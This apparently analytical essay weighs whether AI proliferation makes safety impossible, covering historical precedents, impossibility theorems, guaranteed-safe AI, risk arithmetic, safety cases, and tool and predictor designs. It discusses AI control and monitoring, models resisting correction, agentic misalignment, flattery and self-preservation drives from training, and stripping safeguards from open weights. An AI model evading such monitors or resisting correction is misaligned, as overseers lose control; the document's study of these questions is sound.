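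Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been free to copy since 1991. His supporters published its code as a book, which the export rules let anyone send abroad, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into computers. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of another encryption method. By 2000, court rulings and presidential decisions had undone most of the export controls.

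The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but everyone who banks or shops online uses it too. The controls could not last because businesses wanted the technology as much as privacy campaigners did, and it had no physical ingredient to guard.

While the controls lasted, they mostly hurt ordinary foreign customers. American companies shipped them products with weakened encryption, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could download PGP. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick some websites into using the weakened encryption.

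### Two restraints in biology

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and many commentators expected a human clone within a few years. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody has shown one since. There are also almost no known cases in humans of heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo in ways that its descendants will inherit. The famous exception came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

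Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts finds it remarkable that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, which could make them more competitive, even though she knows of no explicit agreement among them (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). He Jiankui's experiment showed that one determined scientist with ordinary equipment can break a rule of this kind, but it did not start a rush to do the same.

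Restraint on human cloning is limited evidence that other technologies can be held back, because it is easier to forgo something few people want. Few parents want a clone, most have other ways to have a healthy child, and a government hoping for cleverer citizens would wait twenty years to see any result.

Recombinant DNA is the harder test, because people wanted it badly. The technique joins DNA from different organisms, and in the early 1970s some of its inventors worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with some experiments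 still off limits. The epidemic they feared did not happen, and the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as evidence came in. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

That pause lasted about seven months. It succeeded partly because few laboratories could do the work, the scientists knew each other, and many depended on the same public funders. Nobody tried to make it permanent, so it is evidence that researchers can stop long enough to write rules, but not that they could have held out for decades against the drug industry.

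### How AI compares

The outcome in these cases seems to have depended on whether the technology needs something physical and scarce, how much tacit knowledge it takes, how strongly people want it, and how easily outsiders can see someone making it. AI needs two rows in the comparison because building a new frontier model is a very different task from copying a released one.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Tacit knowledge | Demand | Visibility | What happened |
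|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | High | Strong in some states | High | Nine states |
| Encryption | None | Low | Strong everywhere | Low | Spread to everyone |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Weak | Fairly high | Weak | Medium | Restraint mostly held |
| Recombinant DNA | Weak | Medium at first | Strong | Medium | Short pause, then wide use |
| A new frontier AI model | Strong for now | Fairly high | Very strong | Fairly high | A few companies so far |
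| A copy of an open-weight model | None to copy, some to run | Low | Very strong | Low | Already beyond recall |

Whether AI has a bottleneck that could be used to limit its spread is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Kembery reports the opposing argument that chips are "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and come from a very concentrated supply chain. In 2024 a hundredfold increase in training computation would have needed as much power as the Hoover Dam. Kembery then argues that smaller, cheaper and open-weight models make chip controls less effective over time. Kapoor and Narayanan are right about limiting the spread of a fixed capability, and the argument for chips is right about limiting access to the frontier.

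Chips are also a worse bottleneck than uranium in one respect, which is that almost everyone who buys them has an innocent reason.

Tacit knowledge limits the spread of AI less than it limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a state needs to build a nuclear weapon, including physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and an institution able to manage a huge construction project. Training a frontier model takes a comparable mix of skills, but a person who downloads the finished weights needs very little of that skill to use them. Fuchs could hand over only a description of a bomb, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights has the working product.

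Demand makes AI look harder to contain than any of the older cases, since companies, armies and ordinary users all want it at once. Visibility makes containment easier, because a government could hardly miss a data centre that draws as much power as a town, though it would not notice somebody running a model at home.

By these measures, the genie is out of the bottle for copies of existing models, much as it was for encryption. A new frontier model is like the bomb in what it takes to build and like encryption in how many people want it, and no precedent has that combination. Four cases can't establish the odds that a technology will spread, and other people picked these four because they are famous. But the bomb alone refutes the claim that every technology spreads universally.

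### The idle argument

One argument for inevitability relies on no evidence, which is a reason to distrust it. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument and illustrated it with illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor cannot help. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

Cicero reports the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's answer to the argument that calling a doctor is pointless if you are fated to recover. Fate may have settled both that you recover and that you call the doctor, because the doctor cures you. So it can be true that you will recover without it being true that you will recover whatever you do.

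A forecast that AI will spread does not by itself show that powerful AI will spread whatever we do. The forecast could be correct because it assumes that nobody will do much to prevent the spread.

Most people who call AI inevitable mean that it has many builders, so if one stopped, another would soon do the same work. Grace quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that sets out this argument, which Bostrom apparently doesn't accept: the more powerful the technology, the surer anyone can be that "somebody, somewhere, will be motivated to pursue it". This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it. But it supports less than people infer from it. Even if any one of ten companies could stop without changing the outcome, all ten stopping might change it. One company's stopping might also change when the technology arrives.

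Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. According to Bostrom, many scientists on the American atomic bomb project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat.

### Grace's case that slowing is possible

Grace wrote her essay in December 2022, when, in her experience, people worried about AI mostly refused even to discuss slowing it down. She complains that the same people would happily try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade some companies to go slower.

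She argues that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people suppose. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also suspects that people treat every force as either zero or infinite, and so dismiss a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. Coordination doesn't always need a world government either. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, though no treaty forbids it.

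Several items on her list were delayed in only a few countries, and most would not help anyone win a war. But the list does show that people can have strong reasons to build something and still not build it for decades.

The best part of the essay is a small game about arms races. Two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is some chance that everything is lost, which costs each player 10. With that chance at 50%, one player's expected results are these:

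| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is to do whatever the rival does. If both expect restraint, both hold back and neither has a reason to change. If both expect a race, both race and end up worse off. A player persuaded that the race is inevitable will therefore join it and help bring it about.

Changing the chance of disaster, *p*, changes the game. A player who builds alone can expect

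−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*

which is positive when *p* is below 45%, so below that level it pays to build whatever the rival does. Above 90% it never pays. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%, and with her payoffs that means an ordinary arms race.

She points out that her numbers are invented and that extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research. This strengthens her argument considerably. At a 5% risk, building alone is no longer worthwhile once extinction is more than 17 times as bad as losing the race, and at a 10% risk the threshold is 8 times. Many people would put the ratio far higher. But a player who is sure that the rival will build still does better to build too, however bad extinction is, at any risk below 90%, because the danger is there either way. (This assumes,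 as she does, that a second builder adds no danger.) So over a very wide range of these values, the best choice depends on what each side believes about the other, which makes communication and ways of checking up on rivals more valuable than warnings about extinction alone.

There are serious objections to Grace's argument, and she lists most of them herself. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that within two years of the leader gaining the capability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He thinks restraint by the powerful only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. Grace answers that a couple of years may be worth a great deal, because public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly, as opinion did when Covid-19 spread in February 2020.

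Others object that a campaign for caution would slow careful developers and let careless ones take over. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow the American ones. This weakens the objection without removing it, because it implies that if the leaders slowed down, their followers would too, at least until they caught up.

A slowdown might also cause problems later. If chips and money kept accumulating while developers held back, progress could leap when they resumed, leaving people less time to notice what had gone wrong at each stage. Grace grants that this is plausible and doesn't claim to settle it. She is only tentatively in favour of slowing and writes that she could "go either way" on any particular measure.

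She has good reason to say that nobody has justified dismissing the idea as impossible. How much it would help depends on how people used the extra time. Berg's colleagues needed only months because they already knew roughly what a safe laboratory looked like, but AI developers have no comparable knowledge.

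## Why absolute safety is out of reach and what can replace it

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work accepted rules that made an accident unlikely. Step 3 of the "genie" argument is that once many people or groups have AI, nobody can guarantee absolute safety, which is a much stronger assurance.

People who think absolute safety is out of reach may have either of two reasons. They may think that nobody can prove even a single AI system safe, in which case safety couldn't be guaranteed even if one careful organisation held all the AI in the world. Or they may think that a proof for one system wouldn't help much, because other people would go on running other systems. Only the second reason depends on AI having spread, which is the concern behind the "genie out of the bottle" argument.

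### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made perhaps the best-known case that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he criticises researchers for assuming the problem can be solved when nobody has shown that it can. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can check a noughts-and-crosses program line by line and control it completely.

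He distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do them good.

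Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds of control gives people both safety and control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" will fail to follow the order whatever it does. Delegated control puts the AI in charge instead of people. An adviser with exactly our values would be of little use, he reasons, so a useful one must have different values, and it would impose them on us or replace us with people who share them. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

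These arguments rule out very little. A machine that fails to follow one self-contradictory order may still follow every order that matters. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such proofs, remarks that this kind of uncontrollability applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. Armies and hospitals function despite it. The argument about advisers is also weak, because a doctor who wants exactly what you want is still useful if she knows more medicine.

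His arguments about knowledge are better. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argued that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. If you could predict every move a chess grandmaster would make, you could play as well as the grandmaster. But you can still predict that you will lose and that every move will be legal. A safety guarantee needs predictions of this sort, which rule out certain outcomes and leave the rest open. He also argued, in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), that whoever checks a system needs checking too, and so does the checker's checker, so nobody should take "provable safety" to mean 100% certainty.

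### What the theorems rule out

One impossibility argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute in principle. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever do something unsafe. For any program X, one can write a new program that runs X and then does the unsafe thing. The new program does the unsafe thing if and only if X finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any given program finishes. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

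Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its work. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), answers that engineers need to check only the program they have built, not every possible one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

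That answer is correct, but the design it recommends would give up a capability people now pay for, since today's agents routinely write and run their own programs. CSER also accepts that a complex program can be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting it.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, where "safe" means never making a false claim and "generally intelligent" means always matching or exceeding human ability. A system could be safe in this sense and still give a terrorist accurate instructions.

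No theorem rules out proving that a particular, carefully designed AI is safe, but nobody has such a proof for a frontier model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The main dissent comes from researchers who want to build the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that outsiders can audit, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

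One of their examples is a system that screens DNA orders. The specification would require it to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or toxic chemical. The world model would describe how molecules cause disease, and the AI would have to verify that the risk from each sequence stayed below a set limit.

A system can qualify as "guaranteed safe" if there is a reliable upper limit on its probability of failure, even without a proof that it will never fail. So even the most ambitious technical programme in the field doesn't always aim at absolute safety.

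Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only route to an AI that people can be certain of controlling, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and *provably compliant hardware*, such as a chip that runs only such software. They expect AI to write the code and the proofs. The finished programs would mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

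People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of code. Many people can read that much code, so Yampolskiy's worry about who checks the checker leaves only a very small doubt.

### What a proof covers

The more serious criticism is that even a flawless proof covers only the mathematical description it starts from, and real chips can behave differently from that description. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

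Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for guaranteed safety in biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what all of human DNA does. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it replaces other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

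(1 − ε)^*n*

If a system has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of avoiding failure is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One proposed response is to let the system run for a limited time before verifying it again, and to watch for signs that the world no longer matches the model used for verification.

They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only if somebody can model the world accurately. This is plausible for an AI that schemes against its operators but less convincing for misuse, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to be right about every plan an attacker might try.

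The best defense of safety guarantees based on a world model is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where other people can challenge them. That is a good reason to prefer this approach to informal testing, but the guarantee still holds only if the assumptions do.

The British government's research agency ARIA put £59 million behind the idea, with Dalrymple in charge. The plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025 ARIA began to change course. AI had progressed faster than the programme's designers expected, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and developers would soon build many of the abilities he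 had meant to fund anyway. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that this progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses.)

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely. The programme is now concentrating on tools for verifying software and on society's resilience, starting with cybersecurity. It changed direction because its leaders concluded that other people would have dangerous AI without any gatekeeper, not because anyone had refuted the mathematics.

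### The arithmetic of many holders

Yampolskiy reprints another author's short argument that nobody can control all advanced AI at once. Even if somebody proves an AI safe, someone else can copy it, strip out the safety features and distribute the result too widely for anyone to withdraw, or independently build an equally capable system without those features. Although the author presents this as a theorem, it describes proliferation, and how often that happens depends on people. Tegmark and Omohundro would block both routes with chips that do not run unproved code, but every maker of powerful hardware in the world would have to comply.

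Suppose there are *N* holders, and each has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose also that the holders are independent, meaning that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. One holder gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

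1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Holders | Each has a 1% yearly risk | Each has a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The risks in the table are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. *N* counts only holders who could cause a catastrophe, which excludes most people who have downloaded a model. The table still shows how fast the required safety of each holder rises with *N*. If society will accept a total risk of 1% a year, each of 100 holders must be about 100 times as safe as a single holder would have to be.

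Independence is a strong assumption. If all 100 holders ran the same model, and its one dangerous flaw surfaced everywhere at once in 1% of years, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1% instead of 63%, though the catastrophe would probably be much worse because every copy would fail together. Uncertainty about the risk also lowers the chance, but by less. Suppose a typical holder's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and nobody knows which. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe among 100 holders is 47%.

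Combining safeguards helps more when their failures are independent. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 will both miss only one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but up to one in 100 if they share a blind spot.

Holders also differ in how much risk they pose. If 99 careful holders each pose a yearly risk of 0.01% and one careless holder poses a risk of 10%, the total is 10.9%. Eliminating the risk from all the careful holders would reduce the total only to 10%, while taking the AI away from the careless one would reduce it to 1%.

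Risk accumulates over time just as it does across holders. A single holder with a constant 1% yearly risk has a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years and a 63% chance within a century. Any constant risk, however small, adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough, but a falling risk may not. If ten holders each start at 1% and halve their risk every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 18%. In the long run, how fast holders improve therefore matters more than how safe they are today.

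### Mistakes by people who mean well

Some catastrophes could happen without anyone being malicious or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

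The same formula applies, except that *p* is now the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

If several companies have equally dangerous models, one of them can publish its model's weights even if all the others think publication unwise. The most optimistic company therefore decides for everybody. Rabbits came to Australia in a similar way. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, introduced them after deciding that a few would do little harm, though many other people could have done so and hadn't.

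"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when any one member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so. Members can deliberate together, defer to others, or require a stronger case for acting as the group grows. The same principle applies to plans that need everyone's agreement, such as a treaty. Any member can block a good plan, so a lone objector should reconsider.

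*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that even the principle's proponents concede that history doesn't support it. That is a fair reason not to apply the principle to every dispute. The objection is weaker where the action could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to record the cases where the lone optimist was wrong.

### How engineers manage without a guarantee

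Engineers do not promise absolute safety. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. People drive over bridges because the remaining risk of collapse is an *acceptable risk*, one that society agrees to bear in exchange for the benefits.

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The test goes back to a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. An employer has to adopt a precaution unless its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For example, it would not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but it would have to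 spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The required cost can exceed the benefit, and by more when the risk is greater. HSE says plainly that accidents will still happen even when employers meet this standard.

No one may run a nuclear plant in Britain without a licence, and the licence requires a *safety case*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe at each stage of its life. For the UK EPR, a large reactor design, engineers listed the events that could start an accident and worked out what would follow if some or all of the protective systems failed. EDF Energy's *Level 3 PSA* then estimates the risk to any one person living off the site, and the yearly frequency of accidents that could kill more than 100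 people, immediately or eventually. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares these estimates with the regulator's numerical targets, one set of which marks the level it regards as broadly acceptable. The engineers estimate how often such an accident would happen, without claiming that it is impossible, and the regulator judges whether that is rare enough.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed the same method for AI. A developer would argue that the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe over a set period was below some threshold, for example 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse catastrophes. They sort the possible arguments into four types:

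- *Inability*: the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: it could, but the restrictions around it would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could, but it reliably behaves as its developer intended.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Open release removes most of these options. Other people can remove the restrictions and retrain the model to behave differently, so a developer who publishes weights has to rely mainly on the model being unable to cause serious harm. Better harnesses could make the model more capable, and Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring progress and reassessing the model as harnesses improve. But once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them if a reassessment finds a problem.

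Each safety case also covers only one developer. If ten developers each met the 0.1% threshold every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would still be 39%.

### Whether proliferation is to blame

The July break-in suggested that absolute safety was not guaranteed even inside a single laboratory, just as it is not guaranteed for one reactor run by one company. The spread of AI is therefore not the reason the guarantee is missing.

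The total risk does grow with the number of holders, as the formula shows. Proliferation also removes the only way to reduce the risk to zero, which, according to HSE, is to stop the activity altogether. A single holder can stop, but nobody can stop every holder once many people have copies. There may also be nobody for a regulator to hold responsible. ONR puts the prime responsibility for a reactor on its licence holder, who cannot pass it on, but nobody is in that position for a model with a million downloads.

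### When the harm is extinction

Some people think it is reasonable to accept a small risk of a bridge collapse but not a small risk of ending humanity. Yampolskiy grants that people can have "safer AI", but writes that where existential harm is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety".

He has a point about method, because nobody can learn from an extinction or count how often one happens. Bridge builders could study collapsed bridges, and reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from past failures, but a figure such as 0.1% for extinction would rest largely on judgement. Most of the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it, either. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally deliberate together to set the acceptable level of risk, whereas AI companies now largely set their own.

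A rule that no chance of extinction is ever acceptable would forbid every choice, because even giving up AI permanently would leave some chance of extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that better AI could have helped to stop. People have to compare the chances, and a 1% chance is much better than a 10% chance.

Yampolskiy seems to agree in practice. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt reports that Yampolskiy thinks research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt, by contrast, argues that imperfect safety measures only encourage companies to carry on, because a superintelligence would find any hole in them, and that the world should pause. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good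 enough".

Leike's answer doesn't refute Hunt, because the verdict can be "not good enough". A regulator that accepts some risk can still refuse a licence, and the stakes make refusal easier to justify. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. If spending £1 million to save 150 lives is obviously worthwhile, then at the same rate so is spending £53 billion to remove that risk, before counting anyone not yet born. The usual reasoning about acceptable risk still applies, but it calls for far more caution than companies and regulators are used to, and it may require stopping.

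### Three aims that can replace the guarantee

Without a guarantee, people can still try to reduce the total risk. *Safer designs* lower *p* for the holders who adopt them, for example by making a model easier to inspect. *Resilience* lowers the chance that an attack or accident becomes a catastrophe, whoever caused it. ARIA's plan to verify the software that protects power grids aims to do this. *Restraint* means withholding existing models, which can keep *N* small, or slowing development, which can delay more dangerous ones.

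The formula alone does not favour safer designs over fewer holders or better defences. If 100 holders each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 63%. Halving each holder's risk, halving the number of holders, or stopping half of all would-be catastrophes would each reduce that chance to 39%. Step 5, which makes safer designs *the* aim, therefore needs further support, such as evidence that they are cheaper or easier to achieve than the alternatives. Their benefit also depends on how many holders use them. If only half the holders adopt a design that halves their risk, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to 53%.

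## What makes one AI design less dangerous than another

A better design can halve a holder's risk only if somebody can tell which design is better, and step 4 of the "genie" argument assumes that people can. People who compare designs mostly look at five properties, which do not all guard against the same danger.

*Pursuit of goals* is how far a system chooses its outputs for their effects. A weather program's forecast may keep people indoors, but the program does not choose the forecast for that purpose. A system that does choose outputs for their effects can end up working against the people who run it, so this property bears mainly on loss of control. *Breadth of ability* is the range of tasks a system can do. It bears on both dangers, because a criminal or a runaway system would have more abilities to use. *Autonomy* is how much a system does before a person has to decide anything. High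 autonomy makes loss of control more likely, since nobody sees each step, and it also helps a criminal who would otherwise need accomplices.

*Readability of reasoning* is how well a person or monitoring program can follow the reasoning behind a system's actions. *Correctability* is whether people can stop, retrain or switch off a system without it resisting. Both protect mainly against loss of control. They help against misuse only while the people monitoring and correcting the system want to prevent it. A company that reads its model's reasoning may spot a customer's plan to poison a reservoir, but a criminal with his own copy of the weights can retrain the model to help him.

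Anthropic (2026) made a similar distinction when it looked for bad behaviour in frontier models from six companies in the summer of 2026. It separated *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which a model pursues motives of its own. A model that only ever obeyed would never show agentic misalignment, but it would carry out any harmful request.

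### Tools that depend on people

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses these three words to reinterpret the initials AGI, which normally stand for artificial general intelligence, a loose name for human-level AI. Only humans now have a high degree of all three, he writes, and an AI that matched the best of them on all three could replace people wholesale. He thinks nobody should build one, at least for now, and that developers should instead make "Tool AI", which has one or two of the properties and stays under human control.

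His chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, gives examples of systems that have mainly one of three properties, which are autonomy, generality and ability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects them to need a lot of managing. He doesn't call tools safe, but a dangerous tool such as a chainsaw poses a different sort of problem from a pet tiger.

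Making an AI system narrow reduces the danger because it limits the ways the system can surprise people. A chess program may play a move no human foresaw, but it won't do anything except play chess. General systems are less predictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it turned out to have many abilities its trainers had not predicted.

In a system that depends on people, a person makes the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, Aguirre wants its makers to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in a safety case. He claims that tools would give people almost everything they want from AI, because the world already has physicists and doctors and could equip them better. Some cures would arrive later, which he considers a real drawback.

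The record of narrow systems supports him. His case for dependence on people is shakier, partly because of his own account. He writes that the general systems of the time left actions to their users partly by design, but largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex ones. Much of the safety therefore came from a defect that developers were working hard to remove. If a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 54% of the time, so somebody has to check its work. At 99.9% a step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and paying someone to check starts to look unnecessary.

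Autonomy is also easy to add from outside. Aguirre listed abilities that AI still lacked and put a 90% probability on developers reaching human-level agency by combining known techniques, such as wrapping a language model in extra software. A model's narrowness comes from its weights, but its dependence on people comes mostly from the harness, the software around it, so anyone who can write a new harness can turn a general tool into an agent.

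A good tool obeys its user, which also makes it easier to misuse. Aguirre points out that somebody who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to commit an obvious crime, whereas a capable and loyal AI could replace the team. He thinks better versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent this, as long as responsible people control access to the systems. But since users can strip the safeguards from a released model, he also wants strict limits on what developers may publish. Even then, he calls tools "probably manageable" only while they stay about as powerful as the leading systems of March 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking skill.

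### An AI that only predicts

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that can grow more intelligent but does not pursue goals. His non-profit, LawZero, calls this design a "Scientist AI". The first full plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), combined a world model that generates theories to explain the world with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are a system's means of acting, and proposes limiting the last two.

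LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* criticizes how companies train today's assistants. It argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of what it writes, which can produce flattery and goals nobody intended. Training a model to imitate human writing may also pass on human drives, including the wish to stay alive.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the alternative would work. Software first records most of the training texts as claims somebody made, with the author and date. For example, "The minister said the bank was sound" is recorded as a fact about what the minister said, while whether the bank was sound remains an open question. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given that evidence and some starting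 assumptions. It can answer at once or consider intermediate hypotheses first.

The training has to be *consequence-invariant*. It may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed body of evidence, but never for anything that happens after people read its answers. Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release each answer. This code includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor itself to estimate how likely harm is if the system answers and if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer when

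log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it stays silent > α

where α is a threshold that people set. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) If answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold and the difference is about 2.3, so any α below 2.3 blocks the answer.

The central result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a catastrophe despite the guardrail, a Predictor would have to understate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. A toy example shows why that might be rare. If harm required wrong answers to 20 particular questions, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. If a single cause produced all the errors, the chance would be one in ten.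 The risk therefore depends heavily on whether training ties the errors together, which consequence-invariance is meant to prevent. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

This is the most carefully argued of the four proposals but has the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the sorting software but don't supply a finished method, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The proof also measures safety against what the evidence gives reason to expect, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will underestimate it and the guardrail will let the answer through.

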